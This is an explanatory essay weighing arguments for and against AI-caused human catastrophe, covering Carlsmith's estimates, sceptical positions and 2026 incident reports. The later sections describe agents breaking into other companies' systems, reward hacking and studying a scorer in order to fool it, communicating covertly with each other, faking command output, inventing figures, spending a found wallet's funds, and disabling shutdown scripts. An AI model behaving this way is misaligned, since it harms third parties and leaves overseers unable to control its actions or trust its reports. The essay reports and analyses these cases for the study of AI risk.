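Halving the probability of any one premise halves the total. If Carlsmith had put the chance that safe systems are difficult to build at 10% instead of 40%, his total would have been 1.3%. Most of his disagreement with Lifland is about this premise and about whether a serious failure would grow into disempowerment. Carlsmith points out that a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from everyone being disempowered.

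In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Small changes to his inputs are enough to reach 10%. Replacing every 65% with 74%, the 80% with 91% and every 40% with 46% does it, and it would be hard to justify choosing one set of numbers over the other. His own low and high guesses produced totals from about 1% to about 40%.

In November 2025, as he left Open Philanthropy for a job at Anthropic, Carlsmith wrote that AI had a "double-digit" probability of destroying the whole future of the human species. He gave no time frame, so this probability is not directly comparable with his estimates for 2070.

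None of these totals applies to Huang's deadline of 2030. Carlsmith's last five premises multiply to 7.9%. With the earlier example's 20% chance of arrival by 2030, the total falls to at most 1.6%.

### Do long chains of premises mislead?

Multiplying the probabilities of many premises can make a risk look too small. People are reluctant to say they are 99% sure of something. Six premises that each deserve 99% have a combined probability of 94%, but someone who never goes above 90% will get 53%. Each premise must also be judged as if the earlier ones had come true, which is hard to imagine fully. If AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage on its own initiative, earlier attempts to correct it would evidently have failed, so later attempts would be more likely to fail too.

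A catastrophe could also happen even if some of the six premises were false. For instance, a laboratory might build a dangerous agent out of scientific curiosity, without a strong commercial incentive. Carlsmith therefore describes his estimate as a lower bound.

Lifland has a different objection, that the framework leads people to ask whether one particular AI system will cause a disaster, when safety requires that nobody ever releases one that does. If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of releasing such a system, the chance that at least one would do so is 64%. Lifland would rather start from a safe future and ask how likely humanity is to reach it. Carlsmith agreed that people need to reach a state in which nobody releases such systems, but he thought that estimating the chance of a good future was too broad a task because it would bring in misuse and risks unrelated to AI.

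A long argument can also make a risk look too large. Someone who knows nothing about six claims and gives each a 50% chance of being true will put the chance that all six are true at 1.6%. That is more than 150 times the 1 in 10,000 suggested earlier as "too small to matter", yet it rests on no evidence. Carlsmith worries that his scenario is "a very specific way things could go", and that such detailed pictures of the future are generally wrong. He adds that most of the people he discusses the risk with are already worried about it.

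He tried to check for these effects by compressing the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Multiplied together, these also give about 5%, but he was already used to the longer version, so this was not an independent test. Because the total changes so easily, the calculation is more useful for finding where people disagree than for settling how large the risk is.

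### Yudkowsky and Soares

According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book's central claim is that loss of control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. Soares told Clearer Thinking that building it soon, with anything like present methods and understanding, would be a "death sentence". The research leadership of his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

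In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) use the same mechanisms as Carlsmith but see far less chance of avoiding disaster at each step. They expect present training methods to produce strange goals almost regardless of what developers intend. A superintelligent system would then use the world's resources for those goals, and people would die as a side effect. They expect human resistance to fail as surely as the best human chess players now lose to a computer.

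Carlsmith's 2021 numbers imply about a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2070 if companies build the agents he describes and have strong incentives to do so. MIRI's 90% figure is for more powerful systems and assumes a weak response from governments, but those differences do not explain the whole gap. To reach 90%, the probabilities of Carlsmith's last four premises would have to average more than 97%.

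A Lawfare review of the book names three questions that the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The last is especially important because weaker AI might help with alignment, or an early accident might lead governments to act.

MIRI's *The problem* (2025) states that "most possible goals" of a superintelligent system would be very bad for people. This claim has the same weakness as Turner's theorems, because developers do not choose goals at random from all the possible ones. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that many different goals would fit the same training results, and that developers cannot tell which of them a system has learned. That uncertainty is a good reason to distrust present methods, but it does not show that more than nine in ten attempts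 would end in extinction.

### Catastrophe without a rebellion

People could also lose control little by little, without any AI system turning against them. Jan Kulveit and colleagues named this route "gradual disempowerment" in a 2025 paper. Companies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and buy things. If AI takes over more of these roles, institutions will have less need to keep people satisfied.

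Suppose a bank lets AI approve its loans because AI does it better. Its competitors follow, and the bank's managers then let AI set strategy as well, since waiting for human approval costs money. Eventually governments draw most of their revenue from automated companies and depend much less on individual taxpayers. Each decision may be sensible and legal. Grey and Segerie classify outcomes like this as systemic risks.

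This route works without secret goals or a decisive strategic advantage, but only if people fail to reverse the trend. While they still had the power, voters could tax automated companies or require human control over important decisions. Growiec and Prettner doubt that such limits would last, because anyone who dropped them could gain a large economic advantage. This route would most naturally lead to disempowerment, and extinction would require further steps.

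Deliberate misuse is another route. Grey and Segerie note that AI might let one person do what once took a team of experts. Carlsmith's 5% excludes both misuse and gradual disempowerment, so his estimate of the total risk from AI would have to be higher.

### Is AI "only software"?

Huang argues that AI is software with an objective and has no will. The Roots of Progress similarly asks whether people who fear power-hungry machines are treating them too much like humans. Someone could agree that AI has no will and still accept the argument that it could end humanity, because that argument starts from software with an objective. A chess program has no wish to win, but it will capture an undefended queen and protect its king because its calculations favour moves that lead to victory.

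Carlsmith compares a misaligned AI system to a heat-seeking missile that pursues the wrong target. The missile corrects its course when the target moves, whereas radioactive contamination, though also dangerous, does not adapt when people try to clean it up. The missile feels nothing, and Growiec and Prettner likewise say an AI takeover requires no "consciousness" or "hostility", only a conflict between the system's objectives and people's, for example over energy or computing power.

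Huang's point is stronger as a claim about persistence. Carlsmith's 2025 essay lists what an AI system needs before it would seek power as the argument describes. It must choose between plans, including some that involve gaining power, then act on its choice and stick to it. Some systems that can describe a plan when asked may never act on one. The system's goals must also extend far enough into the future for that power to be useful. An agent with ten minutes to finish a programming task has little to gain from hacking into other computers, because it would run out of time.

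No part of the argument needs desires or consciousness, but several parts need persistent goal-directed behaviour:

| Part of the argument | Does it need persistent goal-directed behaviour? |
|---|---|
| Very capable AI | No. A system that only answers questions could be very capable. |
| Unintended goals | Partly. The system must favour the same outcome in situations it did not meet in training. |
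| Gathering resources and avoiding shutdown | Yes, for long enough to make use of them. |
| Gaining decisive power | Yes, and it must continue when people resist. |
| People failing to correct the system | Only if the system hides its goals or resists. People could also just be too slow. |
| Gradual disempowerment | No. People hand over decisions one at a time. |
| Misuse | No. A person supplies the goal. |

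Engineers might therefore reduce the danger by building AI that works only on short, limited tasks. Carlsmith thinks such systems could do much useful work. But companies also want agents that can manage a pension fund or help a business grow over five years, and MIRI argues that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. Even if engineers kept persistent goals out of every AI system, people could still misuse AI or gradually hand over control to it.

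## Examining the strongest arguments against the risk

Several academics have argued the sceptical side more carefully than Huang does in interviews, though their conclusions differ. A sceptic may argue that an AI catastrophe is impossible, that it is unlikely, that it would develop slowly enough for people to correct it, or only that nobody knows how likely it is. Only the first claim would justify an estimate of exactly 0%.

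### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the most complete sceptical position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool, that people can stay in control of it without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs, and that its effects on society will take decades. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples.

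"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes inventing new AI methods from developing products and from getting people to adopt them. A laboratory breakthrough speeds up only the first. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had still done little for productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. Learning is also slow wherever mistakes do serious harm. The program AlphaZero reached a superhuman level at chess after a few hours of playing against itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, because developers could not let them learn by crashing.

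If this is right, many of AI's harms will be slow enough to correct. But Narayanan and Kapoor describe their forecast as the median outcome and give no probabilities. The median outcome could be harmless even if there were a 10% chance of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave out military AI, where Growiec and Prettner think the pressure to hand decisions to machines may be strongest. Armed forces already use AI to identify targets and steer drones.

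A dangerous system might not need wide adoption to cause harm. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the risks to come mainly from using AI, and much less from developing it. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so they harmed another company even though no customer had adopted them. One break-in is far from a catastrophe, but it shows that slow adoption protects against only some kinds of harm. The blog post *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that a technology may be unlike earlier ones even if its effects arrive gradually.

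The position has since shifted a little. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but they also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that this might happen, but thought automation was more likely to increase gradually than to leap suddenly.

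Kapoor and colleagues give medicine as an example of a bottleneck. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. They want to know whether testing could become faster, so that patients benefit sooner. This is sensible, but it means that bottlenecks can't be relied on to last as a protection. The delays that give society time to correct mistakes also hold back benefits, so people will keep trying to remove them.

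### Control without perfect alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor want to stop capable AI systems from becoming powerful. Those who fear superintelligence tend to assume that people can't do this once a system is capable enough, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor borrow methods from computer security and other kinds of engineering, such as giving a system access only to what its task requires, making its actions reversible, and monitoring it with simpler, more reliable systems. For example, a company can require a second signature for large payments to stop an AI agent from emptying a bank account, even if it doesn't know the agent's goals.

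They also think that organisations will test AI on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. Suppose a robot's owner asks it to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. The owner would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. This is a good answer to the old story of an AI that takes an order to make paperclips too literally and uses up the world's resources.

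This answer is weaker against a system that behaves well only until it has enough power to stop doing so. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but they regard deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to catch it. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, disputes the claim that control is enough without alignment. The dispute depends on whether detection improves faster than deception, which neither side can settle by argument.

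The argument supports calling extinction unlikely only to the extent that the safeguards fail independently. If three independent safeguards each miss 1 dangerous action in 100, all three will miss only 1 in a million. But if they share a weakness, such as relying on a monitoring model that the agent has learned to fool, all three could miss close to 1 in 100.

Human approval is one of those safeguards, and it would be less effective if AI became very good at manipulating people. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests or at forecasting events such as elections. *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes both predictions as already false or soon to be false.

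Companies also need a reason to pay for safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that among self-driving car companies, the careful one, Waymo, did best. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They concede that social media went differently, partly because it is much harder to prove that a news feed hurt someone than that a car did. Where AI resembles social media, regulators would have to give companies a reason to pay for safeguards.

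### Would self-improving AI run away?

Some warnings depend on the idea that AI will improve itself, then use its new abilities to improve itself again, until it is far more intelligent than any human. Thorstad, the philosopher who criticised instrumental convergence, also rejects this idea, arguing in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that it rests on "undersupported growth assumptions".

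In a well-known version of the argument, the philosopher David Chalmers reasons that if people can build an AI that designs a slightly better AI, which designs a better one still, enough repetitions will produce superintelligence. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) notes that his proof assumes an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next generation.

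That assumption could be false. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh imagines a system in which each improvement is half the size of the last. It could improve forever without exceeding twice its original intelligence. But this limit depends on the size of the first improvement, so it could still be high. The limit is double the original intelligence if the first improvement adds 50%, and 11 times the original if it adds 500%.

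Thorstad also argues that good ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues showed this for computer chips in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. But the doublings continued because companies hired the extra researchers. If AI did the research, each improvement to the AI would also add to the research effort.

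Even if ideas get harder to find, AI progress can speed up as long as research effort grows faster than the difficulty. Suppose the first doubling of AI's ability takes 12 months, and each doubling lets AI do research twice as fast. If every doubling needs three times as much research as the one before, the second takes 18 months, the third takes 27, and the first ten take about 113 years in total. If every doubling needs only 1.5 times as much, the second takes nine months, the third takes less than seven, and the first ten take under four years.

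*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) offers data against runaway self-improvement. Annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while yearly gains on a test called MMLU fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. These figures do not refute self-improvement, contrary to the paper's conclusion. The maximum MMLU score is 100, so gains have to shrink as models approach it. A model that goes from 90 to 95 gains only five points but makes half as many mistakes. Past spending on research directed by people is also weak evidence of what will happen when AI does most of the work.

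Defenders of the idea now argue for a weaker version of it. *Rebooting the singularity* separates a strong version from a weak one, and argues that the weak one is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. Growiec and Prettner describe one way growth could be very fast without being unlimited. They accept that energy, cooling and the limits of chip design could slow AI down. But they think that if machines could do all human work, the economy might grow as fast as computing power, which has historically grown 20 to 30% a year. The economy would then double about every three or four years. They assume there would be enough energy, which is far from certain.

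Thorstad's critique makes sudden, runaway self-improvement by AI look unlikely. It weakens Carlsmith's argument much less, because none of his six premises is that AI will improve itself.

### LeCun: wrong designs and built-in objectives

Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. LeCun thinks the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI is effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). This makes him the most distinguished researcher whose estimate is close to Huang's.

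LeCun argues that large language models are the wrong design for human-level intelligence. They learn mainly by predicting text, which he thinks cannot teach them how the physical world works or how to plan in it. Many researchers shared his doubts about current designs in a survey by Field. Of the 111 AI experts who replied, about a tenth of those invited, only 27% agreed that existing approaches to machine learning could produce AI that outperforms the best human scientists at science and engineering research.

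More recent evidence is mixed. Kapoor and colleagues report rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to check, which is hard to reconcile with the view that language models cannot reason or plan. But in the team's first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the papers that leading AI agents wrote. That result is consistent with the narrower claim that language models are still poor at long, messy work.

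Even if LeCun is right about language models, AI with a different design could still be dangerous. He has been trying to create a different design himself. In a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he proposed a machine that predicts the results of its possible actions and chooses those with the lowest "cost". Part of the cost would be hard-wired, so that the machine could not learn to ignore it. Developers could use this part to assign a high cost to harming people.

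This is a more concrete safety proposal than most sceptics offer, but a machine that plans ahead to meet a built-in objective is also clearly the kind of goal-directed agent Carlsmith worries about. The boat-racing program had a built-in objective too, and it pursued that objective by driving in circles instead of finishing the race. To obey a rule against harming people, a machine must recognise harm, which it would have to learn from examples and could get wrong. Other developers could also leave the rule out.

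Sceptics disagree on this point. Narayanan and Kapoor call training a system to maximise a single objective over a long period "notorious" for producing misalignment, but they are not very worried because they expect such systems to be more useless than dangerous in the real world. LeCun's criticism of language models supports the claim that AI is unlikely to cause extinction soon. His proposal supports the broader claim that AI is unlikely to cause extinction, if developers can specify safe objectives and all of them do so.

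### Intelligence and physical power

A very intelligent machine would still need people to run its power stations and make its chips. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, matters more than intelligence. Modern humans are biologically much like their distant ancestors, but have far more power because of their knowledge and tools. Bales likewise argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI to gain extreme power, and that the case for expecting this is speculative.

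In the magazine *Noema* in 2023, the AI researcher Blake Richards and colleagues argued that a superintelligent AI would want to keep humanity alive because it would depend on people, just as people depend on plants for oxygen. They argued that it could do without people only in a fully automated economy, and that people would have many chances to change course before building one.

Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice a superintelligent AI and switch off the computers. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues call this the "checkpoints" argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), and think it fails once such a system exists. The system could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, hack into military networks, and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to turn it off. By 2023, Schmidt was calling AI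 an existential risk himself, though mainly because of misuse.

That reply assumes a lot. Swoboda and colleagues define a superintelligent system as one that greatly outperforms people in virtually every field, including planning and persuasion, so their definition almost includes the ability to get around human defences. A real system might be brilliant at mathematics and still fail to get into a well-guarded network. More plausibly, people would give AI physical power themselves by connecting it to factories and power grids to save money.

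An AI's dependence on people also protects them better against extinction than against disempowerment, because an AI that needed engineers would have a reason to keep them alive but no reason to let them make the decisions. This dependence may be the sceptics' best argument against extinction by 2030, since mines, chip factories and power stations take years to build. The argument supports "slow enough to correct" for an AI that wants to survive, but it does not cover people who use AI to make a biological weapon. Richards and colleagues also accept that an AI in control of weapons of mass destruction could kill a great many people.

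Swoboda and colleagues see more promise in stopping before anyone builds a dangerous system. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a "Doomsday Computer" was "don't build one". To follow it, people would have to recognise the danger in advance and agree to hold back. No leading lab joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, where Uuk works, called for in 2023. But models could do much less then, and that refusal does not prove that labs would also refuse after a clear warning.

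Swoboda and colleagues also examine two weaker arguments. The first is that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms, but they find little evidence that it does. The second is that AI is dangerous only when people are careless, foolish or malicious, so society should work on those failings and need not study AI takeovers. They reply that several research groups could each act reasonably and still create a danger together. A sceptic could count failure to coordinate as another human failing, but then every harm from technology would be due to human failings, and the argument would no longer help anyone decide what to do about AI.

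### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor have also criticised estimates of the probability of extinction, in an earlier essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. A forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, as car insurers do, or with a reliable theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and understand the physics well enough to work out how often large ones should happen. Human extinction from AI has no similar past cases and no such theory, so forecasters have only personal judgement to rely on.

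Those judgements vary enormously. At a forecasting tournament in late 2022, a quarter of the AI experts gave AI at least a 12% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave it a chance too small to distinguish from zero on the organisers' graph. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that these figures differ by a factor of at least 100, even though the participants had spent months trying to persuade each other.

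Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters' track records cannot settle whether the risk is serious. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another knows them too but never gives a figure below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that if the two forecast different events, it would take around a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would have the better Brier score. They conclude that nobody can detect a habit of exaggerating rare risks.

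This is too pessimistic. If both forecasters answered the same questions, all on events with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand questions would be enough. The more serious obstacle is that someone who is good at forecasting rare bank failures or earthquakes may be no good at forecasting what AI will do.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules encourage exaggeration. They think an unsure forecaster scores best by reporting the upper end of their range, because the logarithmic rule penalizes underestimates so heavily. But the best report under this rule is the average. Someone who finds 0.1% and 10% equally plausible should report about 5%, which is much closer to the higher number but still an honest summary of what they believe.

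Their main point still holds after these corrections. No known method can show that 10% is a better estimate than 1%, and a government that restricts people's freedom because of such a number owes them a better explanation. But the argument shows only that the risk is unknown, not that it is low, and a government that leaves AI alone is also making a judgement about the risk.

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor called catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show whether it is. They compared it to the asteroid YR4, which early that year seemed to have a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements settled the question. The comparison is good, but astronomers got those measurements by taking the 2% seriously and continuing to observe the asteroid.

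### Which arguments Huang uses

None of these arguments shows that an AI catastrophe is impossible. The table compares what each could establish with how Huang uses it in interviews, according to press accounts.

| Argument | What it supports at most | Huang's use of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI will spread slowly | Slow enough to correct | He compares AI to electricity and cars, but wants adoption to be fast |
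| Control does not need perfect alignment | Unlikely, if safeguards fail independently | Central to his case, as containment and verification |
| Self-improvement will not run away | Unlikely | Not reported |
| Current designs are inadequate | Unlikely soon | Not reported |
| Developers can build in safe objectives | Unlikely, if all of them do it correctly | Partly, when he speaks of limiting an agent's methods |
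| AI depends on people physically | Slow enough to correct | Not reported |
| People can stop before it is too late | Slow enough to correct | "Don't ship the product" |
| The real problem is human failings | Very little | He blames the testers for the Hugging Face break-in |
| The probabilities are unreliable | Unknown | He uses it against Hinton, then gives his own figure of 0% |

Huang relies on the first argument but also gives advice that weakens it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to have time to correct mistakes because companies and governments will adopt AI slowly. Huang urges companies and governments to adopt it quickly, and the faster they do, the less time society will have to correct mistakes.

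Huang's objection to Hinton's estimate also applies to his own 0%. A stronger argument would be that AI will still depend on human workers in 2030, which is a reason to expect people to survive until then even if his engineers fail to contain it.

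## Weighing the evidence from current AI systems

Huang's claim that the warnings are not grounded in science is right in one sense, since there are no past cases of extinction by AI. But engineers often study failures that have never happened. A new bridge design has no record of collapses, yet engineers can still load samples of its steel until the samples break, look for cracks after the bridge opens, and check whether the lorries crossing it are getting heavier.

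Researchers can study AI in similar ways. An experiment can test a single step of the argument that AI could end humanity, such as whether training produces goals nobody intended. An incident can be a near miss, in which some of the steps happened but others did not. Trends show whether AI is gaining the abilities that the remaining steps require. This evidence can strengthen or weaken the argument, but researchers cannot use it to calculate a frequency of extinction.

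### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI published its explanation on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The same day, two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Their investigation drew on six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

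The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each task names a program and a flaw in it, and the agent has to use that flaw to extract secret text called a flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs are impossible to break into in the required way.

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but agents with impossible tasks found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared store of software. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved. About 700 agents later joined the attack on Hugging Face.

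Most of the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to get the answers. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they had also read the paper describing the test, and they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. Wijk and colleagues used AI to analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and 97 showed an interest in the scorer. OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so the break-in could not have improved any agent's result.

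OpenAI identifies four patterns behind the agents' behaviour: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and readiness to adopt one another's goals. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend, as the boat-racing program did. During a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks, and the training reinforced this behaviour.

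The test setup was also at fault. OpenAI had left out safeguards that protect its public products, and it later found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI took about a week to realise that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and that it has not published the exact prompt it gave them.

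Neither investigation found hostility towards people. The agents were trying to pass a test, and they were reckless in how they went about it. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task or possibly unethical, but nearly all of them carried on. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this manipulation. None alerted a human, and Wijk and colleagues found at most six that considered it.

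The incident gives some support to instrumental convergence. Of the 100 agents, 66 showed a general interest in gaining passwords or control of shared systems. But some agents deliberately risked or ended their own runs so that others could learn about the scorer, which is the opposite of avoiding shutdown. "Reckless pursuit of a task" doesn't fully describe this behavior, because these agents worked for the group even when this could not help with their own tasks.

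In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents also faked the output of some of their commands, a method they had developed to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues saw only small, obvious trials of this method and almost no reasoning about deceiving people. But people read the same transcripts, so the faked output could have misled them too.

Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the transcripts, and they cannot rule out that it misled them. They did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, so that part of the explanation comes only from OpenAI.

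### OpenAI's other published cases

OpenAI began publishing reports on misbehaving agents in September 2026. By 16 October it had listed 19 cases, most of them from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). OpenAI had often taken months to discover them.

In most of the cases she describes, the agent seems to have pursued its task recklessly. One agent bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds, although it had repeatedly questioned whether this was ethical. Another found a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it and spent money from it to finish a task, reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

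Other cases involve dishonesty. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that one model invented earnings figures for a Californian county after failing to find the real ones. During its training, GPT-5.6 Sol left notes telling its future self to conceal mistakes, including "Be transparent only if asked".

The closest thing to a hostile goal appeared in another set of notes, which an unreleased version of OpenAI's Astra model wrote to itself 27 times during training. In them, the model told itself to disregard its usual constraints and to "feel no obligation to be subservient". This is worrying, but Forlini describes no harmful act that followed from the notes. Language models learn from text that includes many stories about rebellious machines, so a model can write such sentences without having a stable hostile goal.

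Yoshua Bengio blames the way models are trained. If a scoring program fails to detect a cheat, it rewards the cheat as honest work, and the model becomes more likely to cheat again. The hospital case fits this explanation, because an automated grader marked some of the agent's responses as correct. Huang would probably call this an engineering fault. It is also the problem with flawed scores that Carlsmith describes.

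### Anthropic's four cases

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic searched its own records. It announced three incidents on 30 July and a fourth in September, when it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In all four, Claude models broke into real companies' systems during hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but the partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

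In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude had kept writing that it was in a simulation. By September it had decided that this judgment was too generous and that it had relied too heavily on what the model wrote about its own beliefs. It now blames two kinds of misalignment as well as the faulty setup. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to continue even when this could do harm.

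The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to the public library that most Python programmers use. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a login that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Anthropic then reran the model from various points in the transcript with edited evidence about whether the systems were real. Stronger hints that they were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

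An internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised its target was real. This may have been luck, since it continued in most reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other systems after finding that it could not abort its task. Anthropic has studied this last case less closely than the others.

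| Case | Hostile goals | Reckless pursuit of a task | Faulty test setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No sign | Yes, though agents also worked for the group | Yes: impossible tasks and missing safeguards |
| Hospital data | No sign | Yes | Partly: a grader missed some of the cheating |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | No sign | Yes | Not reported |
| Astra's notes to itself | Possibly, but only in words | No | Not reported |
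| Claude Mythos 5 | No sign | Yes, the clearest of Anthropic's four | Yes: open internet access |
| Internal research model | No sign | Yes, until it stopped | Yes: the same |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No sign | Yes | Yes: the same |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | No sign so far | Probably | Yes: the same, and no way to abort |

Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the exercise. It believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. However, faulty isolation does not explain every case. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access in that test.

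The measured rate of such behaviour depends on which runs are counted. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found break-ins in seven runs, or one in 69 million, but most of those runs offered no opportunity to break into anything. An earlier search covered only the roughly 141,000 runs in which Claude might have had internet access. It found break-ins in six, or one in 23,500, which is nearly 3,000 times the first rate. Claude may have had no access in many of those 141,000 runs either, in which case the rate among runs with access would be higher still.

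METR has counted 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The list excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. It relies mostly on what companies choose to publish, and METR warns in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* that much more severe incidents may have gone unreported or unnoticed. Publicity could also make the problem look worse than it is, because companies don't announce when an agent behaves well.

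### Experiments, and whether they are contrived

Incidents show what can happen, but several things usually go wrong at once. In an experiment, researchers can change one thing at a time.

Some results are encouraging. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared ways of improving the behaviour of older Claude models and measured how often the models misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. Training a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on this test to about zero, although giving advice is very different from facing a dilemma oneself. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score, but not its results on separate audits.

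This is evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism about present training methods. It also shows how a developer can be fooled, since anyone who checked only the test would have thought the last method had worked. Similarly, Anthropic's checks of Mythos 5 before release gave no warning of misalignment that severe.

To reduce deception, OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research trained models to read and reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding important information (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*). Across 26 kinds of test, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote that they were probably being tested, and the researchers showed that this awareness itself reduced covert actions, so some of the improvement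 may disappear without it.

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) reported the best-known experiment on shutdown in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*. They gave models a series of easy problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. Several models sometimes disabled the shutdown script so they could finish, even when told to allow the shutdown. In some versions of the test, this happened in as many as 97% of runs.

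Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, offered a less alarming explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* They noted that an early version of the experiment gave models conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they specified that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested complied. Schlatter and colleagues also found that the results depended heavily on the wording. The experiment is better evidence that models persist with tasks than that they value their own survival. Disabling a shutdown mechanism to finish math problems is still a safety problem, but clearer instructions can reduce it.

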